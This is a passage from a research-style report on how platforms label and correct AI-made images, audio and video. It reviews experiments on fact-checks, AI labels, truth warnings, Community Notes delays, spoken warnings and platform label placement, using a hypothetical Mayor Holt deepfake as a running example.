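Immediately after the video, some participants read a fact-check that refuted its claims point by point. It made them believe the video even less but did not restore the politician's reputation. Others read advice before the video on how to question sources and spot false news, which had almost no measurable effect. Only the fact-check was about the video itself, so these results don't show that a message works better after a video than before it. A fairer test would have compared the same fact-check shown before and after the video.

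The fact-check may have had little false belief to correct. If most viewers already doubted that Pelosi had praised the rioters, their lower opinion of her probably did not depend on believing it, so more evidence against the video would not improve that opinion much.

Dan (2025), in *Deepfakes as a Democratic Threat*, reached a more hopeful result with 2,085 participants. Fake videos suggesting a scandal over sex, corruption or prejudice damaged an innocent politician's standing, whether the forger had used AI or ordinary editing. Text-only fakes did no substantial damage. A journalist's fact-check greatly reduced the harm and in some cases eliminated it, including the effect on how people intended to vote.

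The two studies' results may differ because their fakes showed different things. A fake bribery video gives viewers who believe it a specific reason to think badly of the politician, and a fact-check can remove that reason. But seeing a familiar politician say something bizarre may leave viewers with an unpleasant impression that never depended on belief. Neither study tested this explanation. If it is right, a correction should help Holt more with the park video, which has people angry about a sale that isn't happening, than with the boiler video, which appears to show her laughing at a tenant.

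### How long the damage and the correction last

The harm to Pelosi and Buma had largely faded by the end of the week. This is more encouraging than Cohen and colleagues' result for fictional candidates, whose ratings had not recovered after two days. But participants in an experiment see a deepfake only once or twice, while a voter might see clips of it every day during a campaign. Repeated viewing hurt Pelosi further, so it could also prolong the harm.

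Corrections also fade, and a fake can regain influence if people forget the correction before they forget the fake. *It's Nothing but a Deepfake!* (Hameleers and Marquart, 2023) suggests that a correction's effect can last for days. The researchers showed 788 Dutch people a real video of Frans Timmermans, then a senior EU official, talking about climate policy. Some participants then read a fabricated fact-check claiming that the video contained errors or was a deepfake. Three days later, they still found the video less credible than people who had not read the fact-check.

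Other participants first read the fabricated fact-check after those three days. They rated the video even lower than people who read the fact-check immediately had rated it at the time. This suggests that a notice can still change how people see a video several days after they watched it. It does not show that waiting helps, because ratings in the control group also fell between the two surveys.

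Participants who came to doubt the video because of the notice did not change their support for the policy Timmermans was promoting. In the American and Dutch deepfake experiment, the notice also affected one outcome and not another.

This evidence doesn't show how long a warning on a deepfake lasts. Clark and Lewandowsky questioned their viewers in the same session as the warning, as did Spearing and colleagues in the hit-and-run experiments. For a voter who sees a labelled fake on Monday and votes on Saturday, their estimates of residual influence could therefore be too low if the warning fades faster than the accusation, or too high if both fade together.

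### How late corrections arrive

In Brashier and colleagues' experiment, corrections given after viewing came within a few seconds, but on a real platform they often come the next day. X relies heavily on Community Notes, and *Timeliness, Consensus, and Composition of the Crowd* (2025) found that half of the notes that users rated helpful took more than 15.3 hours to appear on a post. The average was 65.7 hours because some took far longer.

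*Beyond the Crowd* (2025), a study of about 30,000 notes on health posts, found that 87.9% of the notes never collected enough user ratings for a verdict, so ordinary readers did not see them. The first note on a misleading post took a median of 10.4 hours to write and another 7.2 hours to receive a verdict.

Adding a note sooner can do more because a note can only slow the spread still to come. *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online* (2025) found that notes reduced views, reposts, likes and replies, and that the absolute reduction was greatest when a note appeared soon after the post or on a post drawing a lot of attention. The study measured the reduction both as a share of the growth after the note and as a share of the post's whole audience.

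Those two figures can differ widely. Suppose the park video has 10,000 views when a note appears and would have gained another 5,000 without one. If the note halves that growth, the video ends with 12,500 views instead of 15,000. The note has prevented 50% of the later views but only 17% of the total, because the first 10,000 views came before it appeared.

Findings also differ on how much notes slow the spread of false posts. *Can Community Notes Replace Professional Fact-Checkers?* (2025) reviews one analysis that found an average reduction of 61% and a later one by the same researchers that found no effect on engagement. The review also describes an experiment in which people who saw notes were less likely than a control group to believe misleading information, so a note may help its readers even if it does little to stop a post from spreading.

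A note under the post doesn't help the 10,000 earlier viewers unless they return to it or the platform contacts them. The figures on Community Notes are therefore better evidence about late tags than about corrections. A platform that knows from the start that a video is fake doesn't need to wait for volunteers. It could show a message as soon as the video ends, which is much closer to what Brashier and colleagues tested.

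### Whom to correct, and with what

The case for a correction is strongest when people watched a deceptive fake before the platform labelled it, because they had no warning and a late message is better than none.

For people who saw a label, a correction is worth adding if it gives them information the label did not. "This video was made with AI" would only repeat the label. A useful message to Holt's residents could be: "You watched a video in which Mayor Holt appeared to announce the sale of the park. The video is fake. She made no such announcement, and the council has no plan to sell." The platform would first need to confirm with the council that it has no plan to sell.

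That message repeats the false claim, but Brashier and colleagues cite research suggesting that restating a myth while retracting it helps people update their beliefs. The greater risk is sending the message to people who never saw the video, since it would introduce them to the story. The platform should therefore send it only to accounts that played the video, and perhaps only to those that played enough of it to hear the claim.

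The platform could also ask viewers whether they think the video is real before giving the answer, to try to recreate the feedback in the headline experiments. This might make the answer easier to remember, but many people would skip the question, and a platform should test it before interrupting millions of viewers. The platform doesn't need to add the question or the correction to an AI-made landscape.

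A correction should not replace the label, even if the platform can deliver it seconds after the video ends. Someone who stops watching after 20 seconds may never see the correction, and someone who shares the video halfway through does so before it appears. Waiting would also leave viewers uninformed while they watch, and Brashier and colleagues did not clearly find that corrections shown after false headlines worked better than tags shown alongside them.

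Deciding whether to send a second correction is harder. If an election is ten days away, voters may have forgotten the first correction by polling day, but they may also have forgotten the video, and a second correction would remind them of both. A reasonable rule would be to repeat the correction only while the fake is still circulating.

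## Choosing the wording, and its effect on unlabelled and authentic media

Twitter's 2021 cover called a tweet misleading, whereas the notices that the law now requires disclose only that someone used AI. In experiments on misleading AI-made images, this weaker wording reduced belief at least half as much as a single warning about deception, and at most equally. It seems to work largely because viewers take "AI-generated" as a hint that the story is false. This inference also leads them to reject true stories that carry the label and to trust false ones that don't.

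### Process labels and harm labels

*Labeling AI-generated media online* (Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes labels about process from labels about harm. Process labels, such as AI labels, describe how an item was made. Harm labels, such as truth warnings, alert people that it could deceive them.

They tested both on 7,579 Americans in two experiments in late 2023. Each person saw one social media post with an AI-made image that journalists or fact-checkers had already found misleading. Any label appeared in a small banner below the image, so the labels were all tags. Participants said how likely they were to share or like the post, did an unrelated task, and then rated how much they believed the post's main claim.

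The October experiment compared labels modelled on those that platforms already used. In December the researchers built labels from separate phrases to test "generated using artificial intelligence" and "could mislead people" alone and together.

| Experiment | Label | Change in belief, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| October | AI-generated | −0.14 |
| October | Manipulated | −0.27 |
| October | False | −0.23 |
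| December | AI-generated | about −0.23 |
| December | Misleading | about −0.21 |
| December | Misleading and AI-generated | −0.34 |

(The two approximate figures follow from the averages and interactions that the paper reports.)

In October the AI label had about half the effect of "Manipulated", a significant difference. Its difference from "False" could be due to chance. In December the AI label worked as well as the warning that the image could mislead. Adding that warning to the AI label increased the effect by about half, but the effect was still modest. The average person who saw the combined label was more sceptical than about 63% of people who saw no label.

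The AI label probably lowered belief because the images served as evidence. A picture of a politician's arrest supports the story only if a camera took it, so someone who learns that AI made it loses the main reason to believe the arrest happened. Participants said that every label helped them at least somewhat to judge whether the content was true, including labels whose wording was not about truth. The 2021 vaccine tweet did not rely on a picture as evidence, so an AI label might have lowered belief in it much less.

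A written argument's persuasiveness doesn't have to depend on who wrote it. In *Implied Authenticity Effect?*, Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan cite a 2025 experiment by Gallegos and colleagues in which labels naming AI as the author did not make AI-written political messages less persuasive.

Pawelczyk and colleagues showed Instagram-style posts to 877 people in Germany in April 2025. For AI-made images, belief that the pictured event had happened was 0.27 standard deviations lower with an "AI-generated" label and 0.28 lower with a "Misleading" label. The "Misleading" label also included smaller text identifying the media as AI-generated, so the experiment compared an AI label with a combined AI and "Misleading" label. It found no benefit from the extra warning, but the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a benefit as large as the one in Wittenberg and colleagues' December experiment.

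### Sharing, recognition and trust in the label

Wording seems to matter more for sharing. In October, Wittenberg and colleagues' AI label lowered people's stated willingness to share by only 0.04 standard deviations, which was not significant. The other three labels ("Artificial", "Manipulated" and "False") lowered it by about 0.19 on average, and the gap between them and the AI label is unlikely to be chance. In December, the AI label lowered it by about 0.07 and labels that included the warning lowered it by about 0.13, a smaller gap that could easily be chance.

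People share posts they find funny or outrageous as well as posts they believe, so a label can reduce belief without reducing sharing. Wittenberg and colleagues point out that a platform may want this from a label that goes on all AI content, most of which deceives nobody. It is a drawback if the aim is to slow the spread of a fake.

In *Labeling Synthetic Content*, Gamage, Sewwandi and colleagues (2025) also found that AI labels made no significant difference to liking, commenting or sharing. They tested ten designs on 911 people, varying the tone, icon, colour, position and amount of detail. But only 81 people saw no label, and they rated their likelihood of liking a post at about 1.7 on a scale from 1 to 5, which left very little room for a label to lower it.

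All ten designs made people more likely to think the images were AI-made. The words "Made with AI" at the bottom of the image had the largest effect, averaging a rating of 3.5 out of 5. People trusted a different design most. It was modelled on Content Credentials, an industry format that lists details of where an item came from, and scored 3.44 out of 5 for trust, compared with 3.00 for the least trusted design.

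These results need care, because each group saw its label on all eight images, and four of the images were real. A higher "AI-made" rating was therefore correct for only half of them. Gamage and colleagues' averages combine both halves, so "Made with AI" may have been the best design at persuading people that real images, as well as AI-generated ones, were AI-made. Anyone who saw the label on a photograph they knew to be genuine also had a good reason to distrust the label, which could have lowered the trust scores.

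### Who the label comes from

A label's wording can also name who or what made the judgement. Weikmann, Tulin and colleagues (2025), in *No easy fix to countering AI-generated visual disinformation*, tested this on 1,018 people in the Netherlands. Each person saw one of ten false posts, five exaggerating the effects of climate change and five attacking immigration, each with an image the researchers had made using X's Grok. Some posts carried a "Made with AI" label, some a fact-checkers' label and some a community note headed "Readers added context".

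All three labels in the study came from different sources, but each stated that the photo was made with AI and that the claim was misleading. The study is presented as a comparison of AI labels with fact-checks, but it cannot show the effect of a label stating only that the photo was made with AI.

| Label | Average belief in the false claim, from 1 to 7 |
|---|---|
| None | 3.07 |
| AI | 2.84 |
| Fact-checkers | 2.76 |
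| Community note | 2.69 |

The differences among the four groups were not significant (p = .14), and Weikmann and colleagues concluded that labels had limited impact overall. This conflicts less with Wittenberg and colleagues' findings than it seems to, because the AI label's effect was about 0.12 standard deviations, close to the 0.14 in the American experiment of October 2023. With about 255 people in each group, an effect of that size would usually not be statistically significant. Taken together, the three Dutch labels lowered belief by about 0.16 standard deviations. The true figure probably lies between 0.01 and 0.30, according to a rough calculation from the published averages.

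That is still less than the 0.34 for the American label with a similar message. The images may explain some of the difference. One Dutch post showed the Frisian Islands under water, which most Dutch people would know to be false without a label. Average belief among people who saw no label was already well below the midpoint of the scale, so the labels had less room to lower it.

Results also differed by topic. On immigration, the community note significantly lowered belief, from 3.31 to 2.56, and it lowered the image's credibility most among people who opposed immigration or distrusted fact-checkers. On climate change, no label had a significant effect in the planned analysis. Each result comes from half of the sample, and Weikmann and colleagues had not predicted these results. Still, a note from other users may be worth trying where many viewers distrust official fact-checkers.

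### True claims with AI images, and false claims with real ones

Every image in Wittenberg and colleagues' experiments was both AI-made and misleading, so a participant who read each label as "false" would have been right every time. To find out whether AI labels help people judge claims, an experiment also needs true claims with AI images and false claims with genuine photographs.

Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2026), in *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, included all the combinations. In April 2025 they asked 1,354 people in the United States and the EU to judge 24 news-like posts, six of each kind:

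- An AI image accompanied a false claim that a migrant mob had stormed a hospital in Birmingham.
- An AI image accompanied a true claim that Lady Gaga would appear in the second season of the series *Wednesday*.
- A genuine photograph accompanied a false claim about an unknown species at Chernobyl.
- A genuine photograph accompanied a true report that people had tried to save ballots from an arson attack.

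One group saw no labels, and another saw "AI-Generated" in the corner of every AI image. For a third group, the researchers deliberately made one in three labels wrong, leaving some AI images unlabelled and labelling some genuine photographs as AI-generated.

Labels helped people reject false claims with AI images. The published model implies that they raised the odds of a correct answer by about 24%. But they lowered those odds by about 20% for true claims with AI images and by about 14% for false claims with genuine photographs. They hardly changed judgements of true claims with genuine photographs. For a typical post, the chance of a correct answer rose by about three percentage points in the first case, and fell by about five points in the second and three in the third.

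People in the study by Höltervennhoff and colleagues seem to have treated a label as a sign that a claim was false and a missing label as a sign that it was true. They kept relying on labels for AI images in the group where a third of the labels were wrong. The researchers had considered that labels might make people think harder about every post, or at least about the labelled ones, but either effect would have improved accuracy for true and false claims alike.

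The researchers also measured discernment, the difference between how far people believe true items and how far they believe false ones. Their measure comes from signal detection theory:

d′ = z(H) − z(FA)

The score is z(H) − z(FA), where H is the share of true claims a person accepts, FA is the share of false claims they accept, and z converts each share into a distance from the middle of a bell curve. Someone who accepts 50% of the true claims and 31% of the false ones scores about 0.5, and someone who accepts both equally often scores 0. The average score was 0.47 without labels and 0.41 with them (p = .046).

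This decline is very small, barely reached significance, and depends on the mix of posts. The four kinds were equally common in the experiment, but in a feed where nearly all realistic AI images accompany false claims, the same label could improve discernment.

The posts with true claims and AI images were also somewhat artificial. The researchers could not find enough real examples, so they rewrote the captions of false posts to make them true. It is reasonable to doubt a news story whose only picture is a realistic fake, and readers might doubt it less if the picture were an obvious illustration.

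The pattern also appears with headlines. Altay and Gilardi (2024) found that people believed headlines less when they were labelled "AI-generated", even if they were true, because readers assumed that AI had produced the whole story. Unlike Höltervennhoff and colleagues, they found no sign that the labels increased trust in unlabelled items. A missing label may increase trust more for photographs than for headlines, because people already tend to treat photographs as proof.

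### The implied authenticity effect

The implied authenticity effect is the possible tendency to assume unlabelled items are real because other items carry labels. It resembles the "implied truth effect" that Pennycook and colleagues reported in 2020, in which fact-check warnings on some false headlines made people slightly more inclined to believe headlines without warnings, including false ones. That effect was about a third as large as the warnings' direct effect.

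Pawelczyk and colleagues tested for the same effect with AI labels in a German experiment. Participants saw 12 posts, half with AI-made or AI-altered images and half with genuine news photographs. In the groups that saw labels, only three of the six AI images were labelled. Seeing labels raised belief in the unlabelled images by 0.057 standard deviations, about a fifth the size of the direct effect on labelled images.

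The increase was significant for genuine photographs but not for unlabelled AI images. The difference between the two increases was not itself significant, and the experiment was too small to show which kind of image gains more.

Whether this side effect does harm depends on the claims the photographs accompany. Pawelczyk and colleagues' genuine photographs all showed real events, so trusting them more made people more accurate. In Höltervennhoff and colleagues' experiment, half of the genuine photographs came with false claims, and people who saw labels believed those claims more often. The German result therefore looks reassuring mainly because of the photographs the researchers chose.

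The overall effect of labels on belief depends on what share of fakes they cover. On a scale from 0 to 1, a label lowered belief in an AI image by about 0.092, while exposure to labels raised belief in an unlabelled image by about 0.019. By a rough calculation, labelling one fake therefore offsets the added belief in about five unlabelled ones.

Suppose someone sees 100 false posts, 20 of them with an AI label. Belief in those 20 falls by a total of 1.84 points, but belief in the other 80 rises by a total of 1.52, so the labels reduce belief by only 0.32 points overall. If 50 posts are labelled, belief in those falls by 4.60 points and belief in the other 50 rises by 0.95, for an overall reduction of 3.65. This assumes that the rise in belief for each unlabelled post is the same whatever share of posts is labelled, which nobody has tested.

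Better AI detection can't solve the whole problem, because some unlabelled posts will be genuine photographs with false captions. Those posts need a warning that the caption is false instead of an AI label.

Platforms could also label genuine material. Pennycook and colleagues found that "Verified" labels on some headlines removed the implied truth effect, and YouTube now marks some videos as "Captured with a camera" when their origin data supports it. But a genuine photograph with a false caption would also qualify for a camera label. Viewers who read "AI-generated" as "false" could easily read "captured with a camera" as "true", so a platform should test for this misreading before adopting the label widely.

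### General warnings and trust in genuine video

Labelling particular items as AI-generated may make unlabelled items seem more authentic, but a general warning that fakes exist can make everything seem suspect. Viewers may therefore trust the same genuine video more or less depending on which notice they have read.

Lewis, Vu and colleagues (2023), in *Deepfake detection with and without content warnings*, showed people in the UK five clips of the actor Tom Cruise. Without a warning, people who saw a deepfake among the clips were no more likely to notice something odd than people who saw only genuine ones (32.9% compared with 34.1%). The researchers told another 365 people that at least one of the five clips was a deepfake and asked them to identify it. Only 21.6% picked the deepfake alone, while 45% picked more than one clip and so mistook at least one genuine video for a fake.

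The warning may have caused some of that suspicion, but we can't tell how much from this experiment, because the words "at least one" encouraged people to pick several and nobody answered the same question without the warning. Lewis and colleagues cite more direct evidence from experiments by Ternovski and colleagues (2022), in which a general statement that deepfakes exist made people more likely to disbelieve political videos, whether real or fake.

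General warnings do not help people tell the two apart, and Lewis and colleagues give a formula that shows why this matters. The probability that a video is fake, given that a viewer thinks it is, equals:

(d × f) ÷ (d × f + (1 − g) × (1 − f))

Here f is the share of videos that are fake, d is the share of fakes that the viewer catches, and g is the share of genuine videos that the viewer correctly accepts. If the viewer judges 65% of each kind correctly and one video in five is fake, 32% of suspected videos are actually fake. If one video in 100 is fake, the figure is less than 2%. A warning that only makes people more suspicious of an ordinary feed will therefore mostly make them suspect genuine videos.

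The general warning in Clark and Lewandowsky's second experiment therefore looks better than it would on a platform, where most people who read it would then watch something real.

### False labels on genuine media

A platform can also put an AI label on a genuine recording, by mistake or because someone has misled it. In Hameleers and Marquart's study, fabricated fact-checks made a genuine speech less credible, but participants were more sceptical of the fact-check that called the speech a deepfake than of the one that claimed it contained errors. An extreme accusation may itself arouse suspicion. Viewers might accept a platform's small "AI-generated" label more readily because it is less dramatic.

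Some people have a motive to get genuine media labelled as AI-made. Lewis and colleagues describe the "liar's dividend", the advantage that deepfakes give to anyone who wants to dismiss a genuine recording. If a real video showed Ines Holt promising a contract to a friend, her supporters could report it as AI-made. A label from the platform would help her more than her own denial, because it would seem to come from a neutral party. People can also mistake genuine media for fakes honestly. In March 2022, supporters of Ukraine dismissed a genuine video of Vladimir Putin as a deepfake because of a visual glitch near his hand.

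Complaints from users are a poor guide to how often labels are wrong. In Höltervennhoff and colleagues' study, 67% of participants in the group with perfectly accurate labels thought they had seen unlabelled AI images, and 49% thought they had seen labels on genuine photographs. The questions may have prompted those answers by leading participants to expect errors. Users' complaints are sometimes justified, however. Meta replaced "Made with AI" with "AI Info" after people objected that it had wrongly labelled their photographs.

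"AI Info" is harder to prove wrong than "Made with AI", but viewers learn less from it. A precise label is better. If someone uses AI only to remove a lamp post from a photograph, "Edited with AI" is accurate, while "AI-generated" is inaccurate and "Manipulated" wrongly suggests deceit.

Sometimes a label should describe what was changed in an image rather than how it was changed. In one of Pawelczyk and colleagues' images, someone had changed the message on a sign shown with the activist Greta Thunberg. The researchers acknowledged that this might have been ordinary photo editing, in which case an AI label would be false. A warning that the sign originally had a different message would be correct and more useful.

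### Wording for four kinds of post

A platform can show an AI label and a truth warning together. For the fake park video, it could write "Made with AI. Mayor Holt did not announce a sale." None of these experiments tested a label with such a specific correction, but in Wittenberg and colleagues' December experiment, an AI label combined with a general warning lowered belief more than either did alone. Labelling an honest AI illustration "AI-made illustration of a real event" might prevent some needless doubt, though this wording also needs testing.

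The table applies the two kinds of wording to four posts from Holt's town, assuming that the platform places each one correctly.

| Post | What viewers learn from an AI label | What viewers learn from a truth warning | Likely error |
|---|---|---|---|
| False claim, AI image: Holt announces the sale of the park | AI made the video | Holt never made the announcement | With only an AI label, thinking that the town used AI to present a real decision |
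| True claim, AI image: a picture of the library that opens next week | AI made the picture | Nothing, because no warning applies | Doubting that the library will open |
| False claim, real image: an old photograph of diggers in the park, with a caption saying that the buyer has started work | Nothing, because no label applies | The caption is false | Without a truth warning, taking the missing AI label as a sign that the caption is true |
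| True claim, real image: a photograph of last night's council meeting | Nothing, because no label applies | Nothing, because no warning applies | Doubting the photograph after a general warning about fakes |

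## Fitting covers and tags to images, audio and video on a platform

People take in a picture at a glance, but they watch a video over seconds or minutes, and they may hear a recording without looking at a screen. A well-worded label can therefore fail if it sits in the wrong place for its medium. It can also fail if it disappears when someone copies the item.

### Images

An image has no opening seconds in which to show a notice, so a platform that wants people to read the notice first has to hide the picture. In Gruzd and colleagues' imitation of Facebook, blurring the picture reduced interactions no more than a footnote did, so there is little reason to hide an ordinary AI image. Hiding a distressing image may not make it easier to look at either. *A nervous wait* (Takarangi, Bridgland and Simister, 2023) found that Instagram's sensitive-content screens, which blur an image behind a warning,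 made people anxious before they saw the image and did not soften their reactions to it.

A mark on an image leaves the image visible. The platform can draw the mark over the image in its app or write it into the image file. Both look the same in a feed, but a mark drawn in the app disappears when someone downloads the image and posts it elsewhere. A mark in the file survives the download, though anyone can crop it out if it sits in a corner.

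The next platform can add its own label if the file still carries hidden data identifying it as AI-made, but often it doesn't. For *Drowning in AI Slop*, Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026) posted AI-made files to Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube in September and then downloaded the copies they could. Most of the hidden signals were gone, except those that OpenAI's and Google's own checking tools could read. Only TikTok consistently wrote its own AI label into the downloaded file.

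A mark has room for only a few words, but a longer label may not change belief much. In *Examining the Impact of Label Detail and Content Stakes on User Perceptions*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) showed 105 participants, nearly all undergraduates, AI images with one of three labels. The shortest read "AI-generated", the next added a description and the name of the AI model, and the longest also warned that the image might not represent real events. Participants found the longest label clearest, but the choice of label made no significant difference to how believable they found the images (p = .156). Every AI image had a label, so the experiment can't show whether any of the three worked better than none. The experiment was also small. In a much larger one by Wittenberg and colleagues, a warning that an image could mislead did add to the effect of an AI label.

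Few people tap a short label to see the details behind it. Meta's *Labeling AI Content* reports that over 29 days in October 2024, Facebook displayed its "AI info" label more than 380 billion times and people acted on it about 26 million times, roughly once in every 15,000 displays. On Instagram the rate was about once in 17,000. Meta counts a display whenever the label appears on a screen, whether or not anyone notices it, so these figures don't measure how many people read the label. But they suggest that the visible words should include anything viewers need to know. If a notice that Mayor Holt never announced a sale were on a page behind "AI info", very few viewers would see it.

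### Video

With video, a platform can show a notice at the start, keep one on screen throughout, or do both. An opening notice can be large and detailed because it covers the picture only briefly. Clark and Lewandowsky's warnings came only before the video and still reduced its influence, so this kind of notice can work on people who see it. But many people will see the video without its beginning.

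Suppose the fake video of Holt selling the park lasts 40 seconds and carries a label for the first three. If someone cuts a ten-second clip from it, starting at a random point between 0 and 30 seconds, the clip will include part of the label only if it starts in the first three seconds, so nine clips in ten will have no label. If the label returns for three seconds at the 15-second and 30-second marks, 87% of clips will show at least part of it, but only 47% will show it for the full three seconds.

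People clip the most striking moment rather than cutting at random, and someone who wants to hide the label can choose a gap between its appearances. The 12-second gaps in this example are long enough for a ten-second clip with no label. A label that stays on screen leaves no gaps, so removing it takes some work, such as cropping or blurring the frame.

The platform can keep the label when people share the video with its repost button. If they download the file and upload it again, a notice built into the start of the video stays unless someone cuts it out, but a cover or a line of text below the player is lost.

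None of the experiments described here compared an opening notice with a persistent label, so the argument for the persistent label is that more people will see it, not that it has been shown to lower belief further. For the park video, a platform could open with a full sentence saying that the announcement is fake and also keep a short mark in the frame throughout, so that most clips include it.

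### Spoken warnings on Alexa

*Two Truths and a Lie* (Gover and Sharevski, 2021) tested Twitter's two warnings by having Amazon's voice assistant, Alexa, read them aloud.

The experiment closely followed the Twitter study that Sharevski ran in the same two months. The researchers assigned 304 American users of Twitter and Alexa to six groups. Each group heard either a misleading or an accurate tweet about COVID-19 vaccines, with no warning, a spoken tag after the tweet, or a spoken cover before it. The tag and cover were worded much as they had been on Twitter. After reading the cover, Alexa asked whether the user wanted to hear the tweet.

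| Tweet | Warning | Effect on perceived accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Misleading | Tag, after the tweet | None detected (U = 1288.5, p = .917) |
| Misleading | Cover, before the tweet | None detected (U = 1280, p = .889) |
| Accurate | Tag, after the tweet | None detected (U = 1177, p = .490) |
| Accurate | Cover, before the tweet | Lower (U = 1601, p = .002) |

The spoken cover did not lower belief in the misleading tweet, but it did lower belief in the accurate one, from "somewhat accurate" to "not very accurate" on average. The on-screen cover had roughly the opposite effect.

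The small sample doesn't fully explain why the warning failed on the misleading tweet. With about 51 people in each group, a warning with no effect should give a U of about 1,300, almost exactly what the researchers found. By a rough calculation from their p-values, the true share of pairs in which the unwarned listener gave the higher rating is between 42% and 58%. For the printed cover in the Twitter study, that share was about two-thirds.

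It is harder to explain why the spoken cover hurt only the accurate tweet. Gover and Sharevski suggest that listeners may have taken the misleading tweet for an unverified rumour, since nobody had officially ruled out the link it described. The difference between the cover's effects on the two tweets is only just significant, at roughly p = .03, and may not replicate with other tweets. People who did not intend to be vaccinated rated both tweets as more accurate after the cover than other listeners did, which would make sense if they had ignored the warning.

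Participants heard a recording of someone else using Alexa, so they couldn't answer "no" when it offered to skip the tweet. The spoken cover was in effect an advance notice without a choice. The same synthetic voice read both the warning and the tweet, which may have made the two harder to tell apart.

This is thin evidence for designing the spoken notices that the EU's code and India's rules place before a recording, because the Alexa warnings were truth warnings about a written tweet, while the legal notices are AI labels on what may be a cloned voice. Still, the experiment gives a reason not to assume that a warning that works on a screen will work when read aloud. For the "leaked recording" of Holt, I expect a plain sentence in a clearly different voice to do better than a vague one, and a visible label should appear with it wherever there is a screen.

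### How many people open a cover

Estimates of how often people click through a cover vary widely. In April 2020 Facebook reported that when people saw its warnings on fact-checked posts about COVID-19, they did not go on to view the post 95% of the time. But *To look or not to look* (Simister, Bridgland and Takarangi, 2024) set out to extend earlier research in which about 85% of people chose to uncover a single negative image behind an Instagram screen. Its two studies used a series of screens, which again did not deter vulnerable people from looking.

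The two figures measure different things. People scrolling through Facebook pass most posts without opening them, with or without a warning, and Facebook did not report how many would have opened the same posts uncovered. So the 95% includes both people the warning stopped and people who would not have looked anyway. In the Instagram experiments, researchers showed participants a screened image and asked them to decide whether to look. Being asked drew their attention to the image, and they lost nothing by looking.

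Curiosity also plays a part. Flinders University's *Warning screens fail to deter Instagram users from seeing graphic content* (2023) links the results to the "Pandora effect", people's particular willingness to engage with something when the outcome is uncertain and negative. A blurred picture with a vague warning leaves viewers expecting something unpleasant without knowing what it is. A cover that states what is underneath ("a fake video of Mayor Holt announcing a sale") leaves less to be curious about, although none of these studies tested such wording on a deepfake.

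Most experiments on belief make everyone look, so they cannot detect the benefit of people turning back at a cover. If 30% of viewers believe a fake with or without a cover, such an experiment would find no effect. But if 1,000 people came across the fake on a platform, 255 would end up deceived if 85% opened the cover, and 15 if only 5% did, instead of 300 with no cover. (The fall would be smaller if many of the 1,000 would have scrolled past anyway.)

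Experiments can also make a label seem more effective than it would be on a platform. Chen and colleagues point out that people in an experiment have to look at the post, whereas labels in a real feed can be subtle or easy to ignore.

### When covers become common

People's attention to a warning falls when they see it repeatedly, which psychologists call habituation. The best evidence comes from computer security. *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, 2018) used brain scans and eye tracking to follow people's responses to security warnings over a working week. Attention declined with repetition and recovered only partly between days. In a three-week field experiment with warnings about the permissions that phone apps request, people also heeded the warnings less over time. Changing the warnings' appearance slowed the decline.

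A cover on every AI-made post would probably wear out in the same way, and perhaps faster, because it would mostly hide harmless pictures.

TikTok came close to this situation with tags during the pandemic. In *Learn the Facts about COVID-19*, Ling, Gummadi and Zannettou collected about 41,600 videos with hashtags related to COVID-19 and found warning labels on 46% of them. TikTok seems to have labelled by hashtag, since 99% of videos with #coronavirus had a label. Of 143 English-language videos unrelated to COVID-19, 33 had a COVID-19 label. Of 222 videos examined more closely, 37.3% were harmless but labelled, and 7.7% were misleading or harmful but had no label.

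Ling and colleagues warn that people may stop noticing labels that appear so widely, and may lose trust in labels on irrelevant videos. They did not measure either effect. People can easily ignore a tag, but a cover interrupts them every time, so using covers as widely would annoy people and teach them to click past them.

### Where Meta, TikTok, YouTube and X put their labels

The large platforms use tags to label AI content. Rijsbosch and colleagues catalogued the AI labels on Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube in August 2026 and found no covers.

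| Platform | AI items that creators must label | Where the label appears |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook and Instagram | Realistic images, video and audio | On the post for some items, in a menu or description for others |
| TikTok | Realistic scenes or people that AI generated or significantly edited | Always visible on the post |
| YouTube | Photorealistic content that AI generated or meaningfully altered | Below the player for long videos, on the picture for Shorts |
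| X | No general requirement | Always visible on the post |

Meta's help pages had exempted images from its labelling requirement. *Meta Cuts Recommendation Reach for Unlabeled Realistic AI Content* (EconoTimes, 2026) reported that the company extended the requirement to photorealistic images on 2 December 2026. Meta will limit the reach of unlabelled items it detects, according to *Meta Signals Major Shift Against the Unlabeled AI-Generated Content* (Harrison Dupré, 2026). Creators can restore that reach by adding the label or asking for a review. Obviously unreal content and minor edits need no label.

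The position of Meta's label depends on how much of the item AI made. MediaPost's *Meta To Make Labels For Content Edited, Modified By AI Tools* reported that Meta would move the label for AI-edited images from beneath the user's name to a menu, but leave the label for fully generated images where it was. This is sensible for trivial edits, but when an edit changes what a picture appears to prove, very few viewers would see a label in a menu.

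YouTube's AI labels depend partly on how realistic a video is. Unrealistic, animated or slightly altered videos carry the disclosure only in the expanded description, according to YouTube's *Improving AI labels for viewers and creators* (2026). Since May, YouTube has also added labels automatically when it detects significant photorealistic AI use. Creators can change a label they think is wrong, unless they used YouTube's own AI tools or the file's metadata shows that AI made all of it. TikTok, however, does not let creators remove an automatic label, according to *Governance of AI-Generated Content* (Gao, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 40 platforms' policies. In October, YouTube also began to identify AI-made music, according to *YouTube labels AI-generated music* (Hutchinson, 2026).

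X applies some labels automatically without explaining how it detects AI. *X experiments with expanded AI transparency labels* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that in November X showed examples of more detailed labels that would state how someone had used AI in a post. The detail should help creators dispute mistakes.

Platforms still use covers, but for other reasons. Meta's *Providing context on sensitive or misleading content* lists violent or graphic images, some nudity and posts about suicide among the content Facebook puts behind a warning screen. For potentially misleading posts in the United States, it describes community notes instead. A fake video of Holt selling the park would therefore get a tag and perhaps a note on Facebook in the United States, while a graphic AI image could get a cover because it was graphic.

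### How much AI media carries a label

A label's position matters only for items that get a label. Rijsbosch and colleagues searched for posts on subjects such as war, migrants and politicians, and examined a random sample of 400. They identified 43 deepfakes, of which only 14 (33%) had an AI label from the platform or the creator. With so few deepfakes, the true share could be from about 20% to 48%. It might also be lower because the researchers counted a post as AI-made only when they saw clear signs, so they probably missed the best fakes. The deepfakes they found in the study as a whole had a median of 160,000 views.

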